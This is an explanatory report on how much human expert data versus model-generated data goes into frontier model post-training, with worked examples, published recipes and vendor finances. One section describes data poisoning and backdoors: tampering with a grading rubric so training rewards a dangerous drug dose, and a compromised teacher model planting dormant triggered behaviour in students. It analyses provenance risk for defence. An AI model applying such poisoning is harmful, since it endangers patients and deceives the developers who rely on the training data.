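# Human expert data and synthetic data in frontier model post-training: their shares, their filtering, and the risk of data poisoning

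## Where people and models supply data in post-training

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it from the web. Post-training is the further training that makes the model useful, capable at tasks and well behaved. It uses different data, such as example answers, comparisons between answers, problems with an automatic check and lists of grading criteria. When developers first trained chatbots this way, only people could produce that data to a good enough standard. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on the subject, says this changed with models of the GPT-4 class, which were the first reliable enough to write training answers and judge the answers of other models. Models now contribute to every stage. People still contribute to most, but their role varies a lot from one stage to the next.

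### The stages in order

Post-training begins with prompts, the questions and instructions that the model will face in training. People can write them, developers can take them from logs of chatbot conversations, and models can generate them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Instruct, in which people write a small set of instructions and a model generates new tasks from them over repeated rounds, along with the answers. Models also rewrite existing prompts, for instance to make them harder.

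In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce a given answer to each prompt. This is the only stage where the model can imitate text that a person wrote. More often, a stronger model writes the answers. Lambert thinks synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones at this stage, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Developers also use rejection sampling, in which the model being trained writes several answers to one prompt, a grader scores them, and only the best go into the training set.

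Preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. Models usually write both answers, so a person may contribute only a click. The labels are used to train a reward model, which learns to give the preferred answer a higher score and can then score any number of new answers without a person reading them. The main model is trained against those scores, and the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model can also supply the label, which costs less than a cent by Lambert's estimate, compared with $1 to more than $10 for a human label. Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022 was the first large documented case. People wrote a list of principles, such as being truthful and not encouraging violence, and a model used them to revise answers and to pick the better of two.

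Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A person can write a maths problem with a known answer, or a programming task with unit tests that check the code. The model being trained writes every attempt. If it has to act through software tools, it also needs a setting to act in, and the task, setting and grader together make up an RL environment. Models can supply all of those parts. In an example from Van Duijn and colleagues, one model invents a forecasting tool, a user who asks about the weekend weather in Leiden, and the right answer. Another model calls the tool, reads a simulated forecast and replies. A verifier keeps the record only if the call and the reply both match.

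Many questions have no single right answer. For these, developers use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and an LLM judge, which is a language model that decides whether an answer meets those criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, "the answer is correct".

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. People often use the word for plain SFT on a teacher's text. In the stricter sense the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). In the on-policy form, now common, the student writes the text itself and the teacher rates every token of it. If $a_t$ is a token and $s_t$ is all the text before it, the training signal in Lambert's account is

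$$A_t = \log \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where the top of the fraction is the probability that the teacher gives the token and the bottom is the student's. A token that the teacher finds likelier than the student did gets a positive signal, and training makes the student likelier to write it again. Apart from some of the prompts, no person supplies anything at this point. Whatever experts taught the teacher reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities, and no record of who contributed what comes along with it.

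*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) shows that the mix of stages has changed quickly. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 had three steps, and people made the data for the first two: SFT on human demonstrations, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. By late 2024 open recipes had added RLVR as a last stage, and in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model mainly on large-scale reinforcement learning, with SFT in support. The pattern in 2026 is to train several specialist models, each on one domain such as maths or coding, and merge them into one general model by on-policy distillation. Developers do this partly because a single run on maths, code and tool use together eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 introduced this approach with about six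 specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 merges its specialists by SFT on their written reasoning instead of on-policy distillation. The survey includes no 2026 recipes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### One medical question from start to finish

A question from the medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues released illustrates the division of labour. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (far too much acid in the blood). The standard formula multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. Giving all of that at once risks overcorrection, so the reference answer is an initial dose of about 150 mEq.

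The model GPT-4o wrote the rubric for this item, but suppose a physician had written both the question and the rubric. This is plausible because Gunjal and colleagues also ran an experiment with human-written rubrics from HealthBench, a test made of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. This item's question is 44 words long. Its rubric totals a little under 200 words and has seven criteria, such as applying the formula, recommending about 150 mEq, and explaining why the first dose is only partial.

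A model then writes, say, ten variants. If it changes the patient's weight to 80 kg, the full correction becomes 960 mEq, so it must also rewrite the criteria that mention 780 mEq. Any error in those changes goes into the training data unless a later check catches it.

The model under training then attempts each of the eleven questions 16 times, the number that Gunjal and colleagues used. An LLM judge (theirs was GPT-4o mini) reads every attempt alongside the rubric. In the simplest version it gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of yeses:

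$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, which makes 5.3 in total for this rubric. An attempt that applies the formula to the right patient data and then recommends the whole 780 mEq collects 1.7 of that, a reward of 0.32. An attempt that recommends 150 mEq, explains why, and leaves out only the optional remark collects 5.0, a reward of 0.94. (Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from a looser version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and returns a single score.)

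Last, the training algorithm compares the attempts at the same question. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the wording of better-than-average attempts more likely and that of worse ones less likely.

A percentage of human data can be close to meaningless unless it is clear what it is a percentage of. If an attempt averages 400 words, which is a guess, the 176 attempts in one pass over the eleven questions give the model about 70,000 words to learn from. The physician wrote about 220 words, equal to 0.3% of that total. But in this kind of training the model learns only from its own attempts; the question prompts them, and the rubric goes to the judge. The physician's share of the training text is therefore zero, even though the physician's criteria, copied and adapted into the variants, determine which attempts the training reinforces.

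### What counts as synthetic

Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the course that goes with his book, defines synthetic data as any training data "generated in some part from another AI model", and calls this definition very broad. It covers both a rubric that a model drafted and two physicians corrected, and a model-written question that no person ever saw. The definition is easy to apply, because one only has to know whether a model took part, but it allows a dataset to be 100% synthetic and still have a person's judgement in every item.

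Most of the interesting cases are mixed, as when a person edits a model's draft. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 7,034 medical questions from real chatbot users, each with a pair of model answers. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each pair, and a group of 111 physicians revised the drafts. Two physicians had to agree on each rubric before it was final, and three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. The work took 632 physician-hours, or about five and a half minutes per item. That is not long for two people to read two answers and a draft of up to 20 criteria, so "physician-verified" here probably means a quick professional look more often than a thorough rewrite.

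A model may also expand on a human-written example, as with the ten variants of the acidosis question. Lyu and colleagues extended this approach by working with the physicians to condense the rubrics into 119 general principles. GPT-5.1 then used these principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions, without a physician writing any of them.

Sometimes people supply only the grader, or only the material used to build one. In *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians drew up a framework of reusable criteria for medicine, such as whether an answer handles safety constraints. For each question, models pick the relevant criteria and write a specific rubric, and the experts study cases where they disagree with the judge. The principles in Constitutional AI are the same sort of contribution.

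Human involvement can be smaller still. In *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), models generated medical prompts and rubrics from case reports, a filtering step removed 11.6% of the rubric items, and a senior medical student reviewed 130 question-and-rubric pairs, of which four failed. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), three models each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt, and the pipeline keeps those that all three support. Agreement between models replaces expert review, which is fine as long as the three don't share a misconception. *Rubricon* (2026) uses model-written rubrics for the training reward and physicians' rubrics only to evaluate the result on 500 held-out prompts.

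### Experts, annotators and users

Human data comes from experts, general annotators and users. Experts have professional or academic skill in the subject, and developers pay them, often through a data vendor, to produce prompts, answers, preferences, rubrics, tasks or graders. Data vendors recruit people and sell the data they produce. Scale AI, for example, supplied human preference data that NVIDIA used in its models. General annotators are also paid, but their tasks require care and good language skills rather than a degree. They might choose the more helpful of two answers, or relabel examples that a model proposed, as annotators did for the WANLI dataset. Users come to a chatbot for their own purposes and are not hired to produce data, but developers can train on their prompts and votes.

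Preference labels depend partly on who gives them. Lyu and colleagues collected pairs of answers that already had preference labels, mostly from ordinary users, and three physicians relabelled each pair. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. They matched the users' labels only 60 to 64% of the time, so they were evidently seeing something the users weren't. But this gap of six to ten points is much smaller than the 30% of cases on which two physicians disagreed, and a single expert's label is less reliable than the word "expert" suggests.

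The groups also differ in how much is known about the people in them. A vendor has at least a name and a claimed qualification for each of its experts. Much of the user data in *ClinAlign* came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can vote between two models' answers.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. An accidental error in a rubric can do as much damage, but nobody designed it to evade checks. One possible goal of poisoning is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a certain cue is present, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. Without the cue the model acts normally, so ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor.

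In the acidosis example, suppose someone alters the physician's rubric to reward recommending the full 780 mEq. The variants inherit the change, the judge applies it, and training pushes the model towards recommending a dangerous dose. The attacker wrote none of the text the model learned from, so an auditor who searched the 70,000 words for planted text would find only the model's own attempts. To find the tampering, the auditor would have to check the rubric.

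The source of the data determines who could poison it and how far the poisoning would spread. Writers, annotators, users and the vendor's staff could poison human data, but most of them touch a limited number of items. With synthetic data, the weak point is the model that generates it. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the teacher, or any stage of the generating pipeline, can insert malicious examples that lie dormant in the student until something triggers them. Synthetic datasets are usually too large to audit in full, and a developer who uses another company's model as the teacher can't see what went into it. The trained model may also generate data for the next one.

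Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. This carries over reasonably well to data poisoning. A dishonest annotator adds some odd labels to many honest ones, whereas a teacher model with a planted behavior repeats it wherever it applies, and that consistency makes it look like a legitimate pattern in the data.

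A malicious person could influence much of the post-training data even when people write only a small share of it. The few hundred words that people still write tend to be seeds, principles and rubrics, which models use to generate or grade nearly everything else.

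## Counting the human share in published training recipes

The human share of a post-training dataset depends on the unit used to count it. The most obvious unit is the item, which counts each SFT example, preference pair or RL task as one regardless of length. Counting tokens instead gives long items more weight. An analyst interested in reinforcement learning might count only the RL tasks, and one interested in the data business might add up what the developer paid. An analyst can also count by origin, so that an item is human if it derives from something a person made, even if a model wrote every word of the final version. For the same dataset, these units can give shares that differ by a factor of several hundred.

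### An invented pipeline

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 SFT examples written by models, averaging 5,000 tokens, and 20,000 written by people, averaging 500 tokens. It also has 10,000 reinforcement learning tasks from experts and 40,000 from models. Each task is 1,000 tokens long, and the model in training makes 16 attempts at it, averaging 10,000 tokens each. A human-written example costs $50, an expert task $1,000, and generated text $5 per million tokens. All these figures are invented.

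| | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 20,000 (10 million tokens, $1 million) | 1,000,000 (5 billion tokens, $25,000) |
| RL tasks | 10,000 (10 million tokens, $10 million) | 40,000 (40 million tokens, $200) |
| Attempts at the tasks | none | 800,000 (8 billion tokens, $40,000) |
| Total, with attempts left out of the item count | 30,000 items, 20 million tokens, $11 million | 1,040,000 items, 13.04 billion tokens, $65,200 |

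People wrote 2.8% of the items, 0.15% of the tokens, and 20% of the RL tasks. They received 99% of the money spent on data, excluding the cost of training compute. The developer could truthfully announce that its data are 97% synthetic while its data vendor tells investors, also truthfully, that human experts account for nearly all the spending on data.

The token share is the least stable of these numbers. With $k$ attempts per task, and everything in billions of tokens, it is

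$$\frac{0.02}{5.06 + 0.5k}$$

where 0.02 is what people wrote, 5.06 is all the SFT examples and task descriptions, and $0.5k$ is the attempts. If the developer goes from 16 attempts to 64, the human share falls from 0.15% to 0.05%, although the experts did exactly the same work. The money share hardly moves by comparison. Even if an expert task cost $10 instead of $1,000, people would still get 94% of the spending, because generated text is so cheap.

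Token counts have grown much faster than prompt counts in three public datasets for which Lambert gives approximate sizes. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 (2024) had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. The average rose from roughly 190 tokens per prompt to 500, then to more than 8,000, because the newest examples include long written reasoning. If 20,000 human answers of 500 tokens each were added to each dataset, people would have written half the tokens in the Alpaca mix, 2% in the Tülu mix and 0.1% in the OpenThoughts mix. Counted by items, the human share of the last two would be almost the same, at 2.0% and 1.6%.

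Preference labels cause a different problem. They add a human judgement to text that models wrote, so it is defensible to count a labelled pair as either human or synthetic. Suppose the hypothetical developer also buys 100,000 human labels on pairs of model-written answers. The human share of items rises from 2.8% to 11% if each labelled pair counts as a human item, and falls to 2.6% if each counts as synthetic.

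The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate the share by descent. If models adapted all 40,000 of their RL tasks from the experts' 10,000, and 700,000 of the SFT prompts came from logs of real users' conversations, then 72% of the items have a human seed. If models instead made up all those prompts and tasks unaided, the share falls back to 2.8%.

A dataset called SYNTH is close to the extreme case. Researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities built it for *It's All Training* (2026), mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about each passage, about a hundred times over, and another wrote the answers and the reasoning behind them. Some 80 million tokens of seed text turned into almost 80 billion tokens of training text. By tokens, the human share of SYNTH is about zero. By descent it is very high, though short of 100%, because exercises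 such as creative writing have no article behind them. (The models trained on it are small, the largest using about a billion parameters at a time, so this isn't evidence about frontier recipes.)

Counting by descent also needs a stopping rule. Every language model learned from human text, so in a loose sense everything it writes descends from people. A workable rule is to count only the seeds that a pipeline took in as identifiable inputs, but some cases remain unclear. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on NVIDIA's largest open model, describes search questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers edit. A program picked a well-connected entry, followed a random path of four to eight links, and turned the path into a question. Volunteers entered the facts, but nobody wrote the question or decided that it was worth asking, so whether it has a human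 seed is a judgment call.

The right unit for measuring the human share depends on the question. Tokens are the natural unit for whose writing the model imitates, and money for how much a developer relies on its vendors. Descent, meaning which training data derives from which human contributions, is the most informative for how far one bad contribution could spread, but it is also the hardest to get from published reports.

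### How recipes became harder to count

In InstructGPT, people made the data for both SFT and the reward model, so counting the human-made items would have covered most of what shaped the model. Lambert and Timbers list the stages of later recipes, in which human work contributes less and less directly to the training text. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) with SFT and then repeated rounds of RLHF, using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Llama 3, a year later, went through six rounds. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, used it for rejection sampling, and did SFT on the answers that survived. It then trained the model on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a reward model. The best models from each round seeded the next.

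A preference label from the first round therefore helped decide which model-written answers were kept, and those answers helped determine which model wrote the next batch. Although the labels are easy to count, no particular share of the final SFT text can be attributed to them.

DeepSeek changed its post-training recipe substantially in about fifteen months. R1, released in January 2025, went through a first round of SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more SFT on filtered answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialist models, distilled them into a general model by SFT, and finished with one reinforcement learning run over all domains mixed together. For V4, it replaced the mixed run with on-policy distillation from specialist models. This changed the specialists' contribution from text, which can be measured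 by length or number of items, to largely probabilities.

Olmo 3 kept Tülu 3's sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, while GLM-5, from Zhipu AI, goes from SFT to reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agentic tasks (the model acts through tools over many steps), then on general ones. *Kimi K2* (2025), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes both a large pipeline for synthesising agentic data and reinforcement learning in "real and synthetic environments". The model's successor, K2.5, follows text-only SFT with reinforcement learning on text and images together. According to third-party notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot has since adopted multi-teacher distillation too, with nine specialists. These lists of stages show where human data could have come in, but they don't give the human share in any unit.

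### What NVIDIA counted

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* is much more specific about quantities than DeepSeek's report on V4. For the SFT stage, it gives sizes for seven kinds of data, totaling about 9.0 million examples.

| Kind of data | Examples | Source of the problem or prompt | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, excluding proofs | 3.7 million | NVIDIA's earlier maths datasets | Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 |
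| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | Contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |
| Hardware design | About 1.2 million | Specifications by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, plus altered code | Open-source designs |
| Use of a computer terminal | About 370,000 | Public datasets and DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Safety | About 135,000 | Various, two thirds of them by translation | Models following a written policy |
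| Code for NVIDIA's chips | About 100,000 | Open-source libraries and documentation | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and an internal agent |
| Long web research | About 21,700 | A public dataset, OpenResearcher | gpt-oss-120b |

Models wrote nearly all of the answers, except in hardware design. There, NVIDIA took existing designs from open-source repositories, had models write a specification to match each one, and trained on the original design as the correct answer. For debugging tasks, the pipeline inserted realistic errors into a working design and again used the original as the correct answer. These designs are the only large block of answers that people probably wrote, although most readers would classify the dataset as synthetic.

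People supplied a much larger share of the questions. Contest organisers wrote the programming problems, users of public chatbots wrote the opening prompts for the chat data, and programmers wrote many of the bug reports behind the software data. NVIDIA didn't commission any of this material, which people made for other purposes and left in public. In the invented pipeline, the human data was also the expensive data, but that doesn't hold here. A recipe built on old contest problems could have a human share of nearly 100% if measured by the origin of the data, and 0% if measured by spending.

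Item counts can also grow with little new content. NVIDIA machine-translated its 45,000 English safety examples into six languages and kept about 15,000 in each, so 90,000 of the 135,000 safety examples are translations of material already in the set.

NVIDIA gives no token total for the SFT stage, but its training settings allow an estimate. It packed examples into long sequences and trained on 204,800 sequences of up to 294,912 tokens, then on 19,200 of up to 515,000, assuming that a "sample" in this part of the report means one packed sequence. That is at most about 70 billion tokens. Making up even 1% of that with commissioned human answers would have taken 1.4 million answers of 500 tokens, which would cost $70 million at the invented price of $50 each. Commissioned answers were therefore probably well under 1% of the SFT tokens. The open-source hardware designs, which number over a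 million, may have made up more than 1%.

This estimate does not cover data with no reported size. NVIDIA worked with data vendors to produce especially difficult search questions, each needing 50 to 100 searches, but the account of that work does not include the number of questions. The chat, science and software SFT data also have no reported size.

For one of its specialists, a teacher for general reasoning, NVIDIA set the SFT mix by tokens instead of examples because answer lengths varied so much between sources. The mix has 40 billion tokens: 58.75% for science and other academic subjects, 23.63% for maths, 10.13% for programming and 7.5% for general material. All of them are generated, so the human share by tokens is zero. But at a guess, a few thousand contest organisers and forum members wrote the problems behind a large part of the mix. The maths part grew from 95,164 problems into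 545,431 examples, and 5,751 proof problems from the Art of Problem Solving website became 82,737. The programming part started from about 18,000 problems, some 14,000 of them from ten years of international competitions, and DeepSeek-V4 wrote ten candidate solutions to each.

The number of items also does not predict how much difference they make. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train another specialist, in competitive programming, on only 3,500 problems, after dropping those that the reasoning teacher solved on all eight tries. That run added 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which the reasoning teacher already scored 90.0. The SFT stage had used a thousand times as many programming examples.

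### Other current reports

DeepSeek's method for scoring open-ended answers relies less on human labels. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* still describes a dedicated reward model for chat, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation to train. The company wrote rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify and had the model under training judge the attempts itself, while reinforcement learning improved both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek says this method needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but its description of the training stages doesn't give the number of annotations, prompts, rubrics or environments.

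In the report, DeepSeek describes a platform for running agents that manages "hundreds of thousands of concurrent sandbox instances", a sandbox being an isolated computer in which an agent can act safely. This figure measures computing capacity, not the number of environments. The number of distinct tasks could be far smaller, because a thousand attempts at one task would fill a thousand sandboxes. It could also be far larger over a whole training run, because the figure counts only the sandboxes running at one time.

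Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models". *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* describes human preference data as a direct signal of whether better benchmark scores also mean a better experience for users. DeepLearning.AI's article *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports more than 5 million science and maths questions and more than 160,000 coding questions in the post-training data, but lists the full set of datasets and data providers as undisclosed.

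Kili Technology, a data vendor and so not a neutral observer, adds that Microsoft derived 265,617 verified software environments from 102 million GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to code). Kili calls this a survival rate of 5.5%, but the correct rate for those numbers is 0.26%. Kili may have taken its percentage from a later step, since 5.5% would fit a starting pool of about 4.8 million. Kili also points out that Microsoft's "no synthetic data" claim holds only for pre-training, because models synthesised some of the software problems and tool-use settings for reinforcement learning.

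*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean developer Upstage, shows why the human share can differ by language. The model's first phase of reinforcement learning used about 200,000 prompts. Korean problems made up about half of the maths and science category, and all of them were synthetic because there weren't enough existing Korean problems to collect. English problems could have been collected from old exams and contests.

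*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the most recent of these reports, contains a small sign that developers still collect preferences. NVIDIA used some "newly collected preference data" to train a specialist in chat and human preferences, by a method close to the one for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The passage gives neither the amount of data nor the source of the labels, which could be vendors' experts, general annotators, users or another model.

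| Model | Human material | Synthetic material | RL tasks or environments | Missing from the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Contest problems, bug reports, users' prompts, vendors' samples | About 9.0 million SFT examples in seven groups, some with human-written parts | 3,500 problems for the coding specialist | Number of vendors' samples and total RL tasks |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning | Possibly the new preference labels | Answers to be compared | No figure for the chat specialist | Who labelled the preferences, and how many |
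| DeepSeek-V4 | A "minimal set" of annotations | Specialists' judgements and probabilities | Rubric-guided tasks, without a count | All item counts for post-training |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Preference data | Some RL tasks | 265,617 software environments, by Kili's count | Full list of datasets and providers |
| Solar Open | No figure | All Korean maths and science problems | About 200,000 prompts in the first phase | How many prompts people wrote |

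The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate a human share in any of the five units. Its entries count different things, including examples, software environments and prompts. The best available number is the upper limit on commissioned SFT answers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which depends on an assumption about price and covers only one stage.

### How distillation from several teachers loses the source

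Multi-teacher on-policy distillation creates a gap in the count that better disclosure of the final dataset wouldn't close. It works like on-policy distillation from a single teacher, except that a different specialist rates the student's answers in each domain. NVIDIA writes the goal as maximising

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D_i,\; y \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ \sum_t \log \pi^{T_i}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

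Here $D_i$ is the set of prompts for domain $i$, $q$ is a prompt from that set, and $y$ is the student's own answer. The domain teacher's probabilities are $\pi^{T_i}$ and the student's are $\pi_\theta$, $s_t$ is the text before token $y_t$, and $\lambda_i$ is the domain's weight. The expression in brackets compares teacher and student in the same way as with a single teacher, summed over the whole answer.

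The only training data in this formula are the prompts. If the developer in the invented pipeline uses its 10,000 expert tasks only to train specialists, then distils those specialists into a student on model-written prompts, the human share of the student's tasks drops from 20% to zero. This happens even though the experts did the same work for the same $10 million, and the student may behave just as if it had trained on their tasks directly.

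DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, more than 100,000 at each position, because it found this more stable. NVIDIA compares them only for the token the student wrote, which worked better on some agentic tests in its own trials. Neither method produces text by the teacher that an auditor could read. DeepSeek doesn't store the full set of probabilities either, because they would take up too much space. It temporarily keeps a compressed internal state of each teacher and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

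NVIDIA's specialist for office work is an example of a long chain between vendor data and the final model. The training tasks came from AfterQuery, a data vendor, and resembled those of GDPval, a benchmark in which models produce professional documents such as reports and spreadsheets. An unnamed "strong model" attempted each task several times. NVIDIA warmed up the student with a light round of SFT on these attempts, then distilled into it a teacher trained on the same attempts. The student's GDPval score rose from 28.9 to 46.7, close to the teacher's 49.5. Without the warm-up, it reached only 35.3. This improvement is one of the largest in the report and started from the vendor's tasks, but NVIDIA doesn't say how many there were or who wrote them.

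The warm-up leaves a partial record of where the student's training came from, because the student trained on text from the teacher's data. An auditor with access to that text could read the strong model's attempts. But NVIDIA deliberately kept the warm-up small, and the text wouldn't show who designed the tasks.

Repeated distillation makes the human share even harder to trace. NVIDIA ran the whole distillation twice. After the first round, it trained new teachers starting from the improved student, then distilled them together with some of the old ones. Each new teacher had therefore already learned something from every first-round teacher. The student also acted as its own teacher in domains that had no specialist.

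One result suggests that data from one domain can influence a model's behaviour in another. On Terminal Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, the final student scored 54.0 and its specialist teacher scored 50.0. The student did especially well on data science tasks, which NVIDIA suspects it learned from the office-work data. If so, an investigator who checked only the command-line specialist's data would miss a source of the student's command-line behaviour.

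But a student doesn't inherit everything from its teacher. NVIDIA found that distillation closed 86% of the gap between student and teacher on GDPval, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. NVIDIA's explanation is that the reasoning teacher had learned lines of reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student rarely produced by itself, so the teacher had little chance to reward them. This seems plausible, and it means that we can't estimate how much of the effect of a teacher's human data reached the student by applying a fixed discount, even if we know exactly how much of that data there was.

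Developers could keep better records than they publish. DeepSeek's sandbox platform logs every command an agent runs and its result, and can replay a session from the log. The company calls this "fine-grained provenance". A similar record of who wrote each task, and which specialist models later trained on it, would be small by comparison, since there are far fewer tasks than commands.

### Open recipes with hidden teachers

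Outsiders can inspect open recipes, but Lambert describes it as common practice for open models to learn from the outputs of closed ones. With reasoning models, developers turned more often to open-weight teachers, because companies that sell access to closed models stopped returning the full reasoning. Developers can see all of an open-weight teacher's reasoning, but its training data can still be hidden. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has open weights but no published count of its human annotations.

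Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training used text from at least eleven outside models, made by DeepSeek, OpenAI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. Each of those models had its own post-training, with its own experts, annotators and users, and NVIDIA's numbers include none of these people. In one maths example for the reasoning teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the problem and gpt-oss-120b judged the solution correct. People at or for DeepSeek had made an unknown number of annotations that helped shape the first model, and whatever human data OpenAI used had helped shape the second. NVIDIA trained its teacher on the solution, and the teacher then scored the student's own attempts. NVIDIA can document these last two steps in full without knowing how many people did the annotation for DeepSeek.

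A count from an open recipe gives a minimum for the share by descent, because undisclosed human contributions to the teacher models can only raise it.

A developer can avoid some of this by training without outside teachers, as Microsoft did. But a model can influence a dataset without writing any of it. According to Kili, Microsoft used Alibaba's Qwen to find duplicates and assess code quality. If so, Qwen helped determine what MAI-Thinking-1 learned from, and Microsoft had no part in collecting the human data behind Qwen.

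## Estimating the human share at developers that publish little

NVIDIA's reports contain enough numbers to put a rough limit on one kind of human data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI publish much less, so outsiders have to rely on short descriptions of data sources, legal disclosures and financial figures. The financial figures are the most informative because they are at least quantitative. But estimating the number of training tasks from a vendor's revenue requires several assumptions, and estimating the human share from that number requires more.

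### What developers disclose

Developers publish system cards and model cards with new models, mostly to describe their abilities and safety tests, and many include a short passage on training data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) lists public internet data, data from third-party partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) separately lists data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data that Anthropic generated internally, which could mean text written by staff or by models. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) lists licensed data, user data, data from Google's own workforce and synthetic data. None of the three cards gives a proportion for any source.

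The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers post-training as well as pre-training. Providers must state whether they used private third-party datasets, user data or synthetic data, but they give sizes only in broad bands for each type of content. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. That band is so wide that the summary might not reveal an SFT stage as large as NVIDIA's, at up to 70 billion tokens, and it certainly wouldn't reveal the human part.

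California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is no more precise. Developers must publish a summary of their datasets that states whether they bought or licensed any, roughly how many data points the datasets contain, and whether they used synthetic data generation in development, for which a yes or no is enough. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

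The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100 for what they disclose, had an average score of about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. xAI scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A developer could fully meet both legal requirements without outsiders being able to tell whether people wrote 1% or 30% of its post-training data.

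### Mercor's revenue

Mercor is a three-year-old data vendor in San Francisco that pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to train and evaluate models. Because of a leak, its finances are better documented than its competitors'. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of that came from makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). Those companies therefore paid Mercor about $559 million. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and the newer developers Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

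The $614 million was 70% more than Mercor's revenue in all of 2025, which was therefore about $361 million. Because the $614 million covers only half a year, Mercor was earning revenue at 3.4 times its 2025 rate. A Chinese summary of the leak, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), mistakenly gives the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier.

Gross revenue is everything that customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. 茄子 puts the contractors' share at about two thirds. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing a Bloomberg report, gives 60 to 70% and adds that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day.

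The daily figure provides a check on the others. If Mercor paid $4 million on each of 365 days, contractors would get $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of the $2 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by June. If it paid that amount only on working days, they would get about $1.04 billion, or 52%. The two-thirds share falls between these, so the figures are compatible. But for the half-year, a two-thirds share of $614 million over 181 days averages only $2.3 million a day. Mercor was growing so fast that by the summer its daily payments were probably close to double that average.

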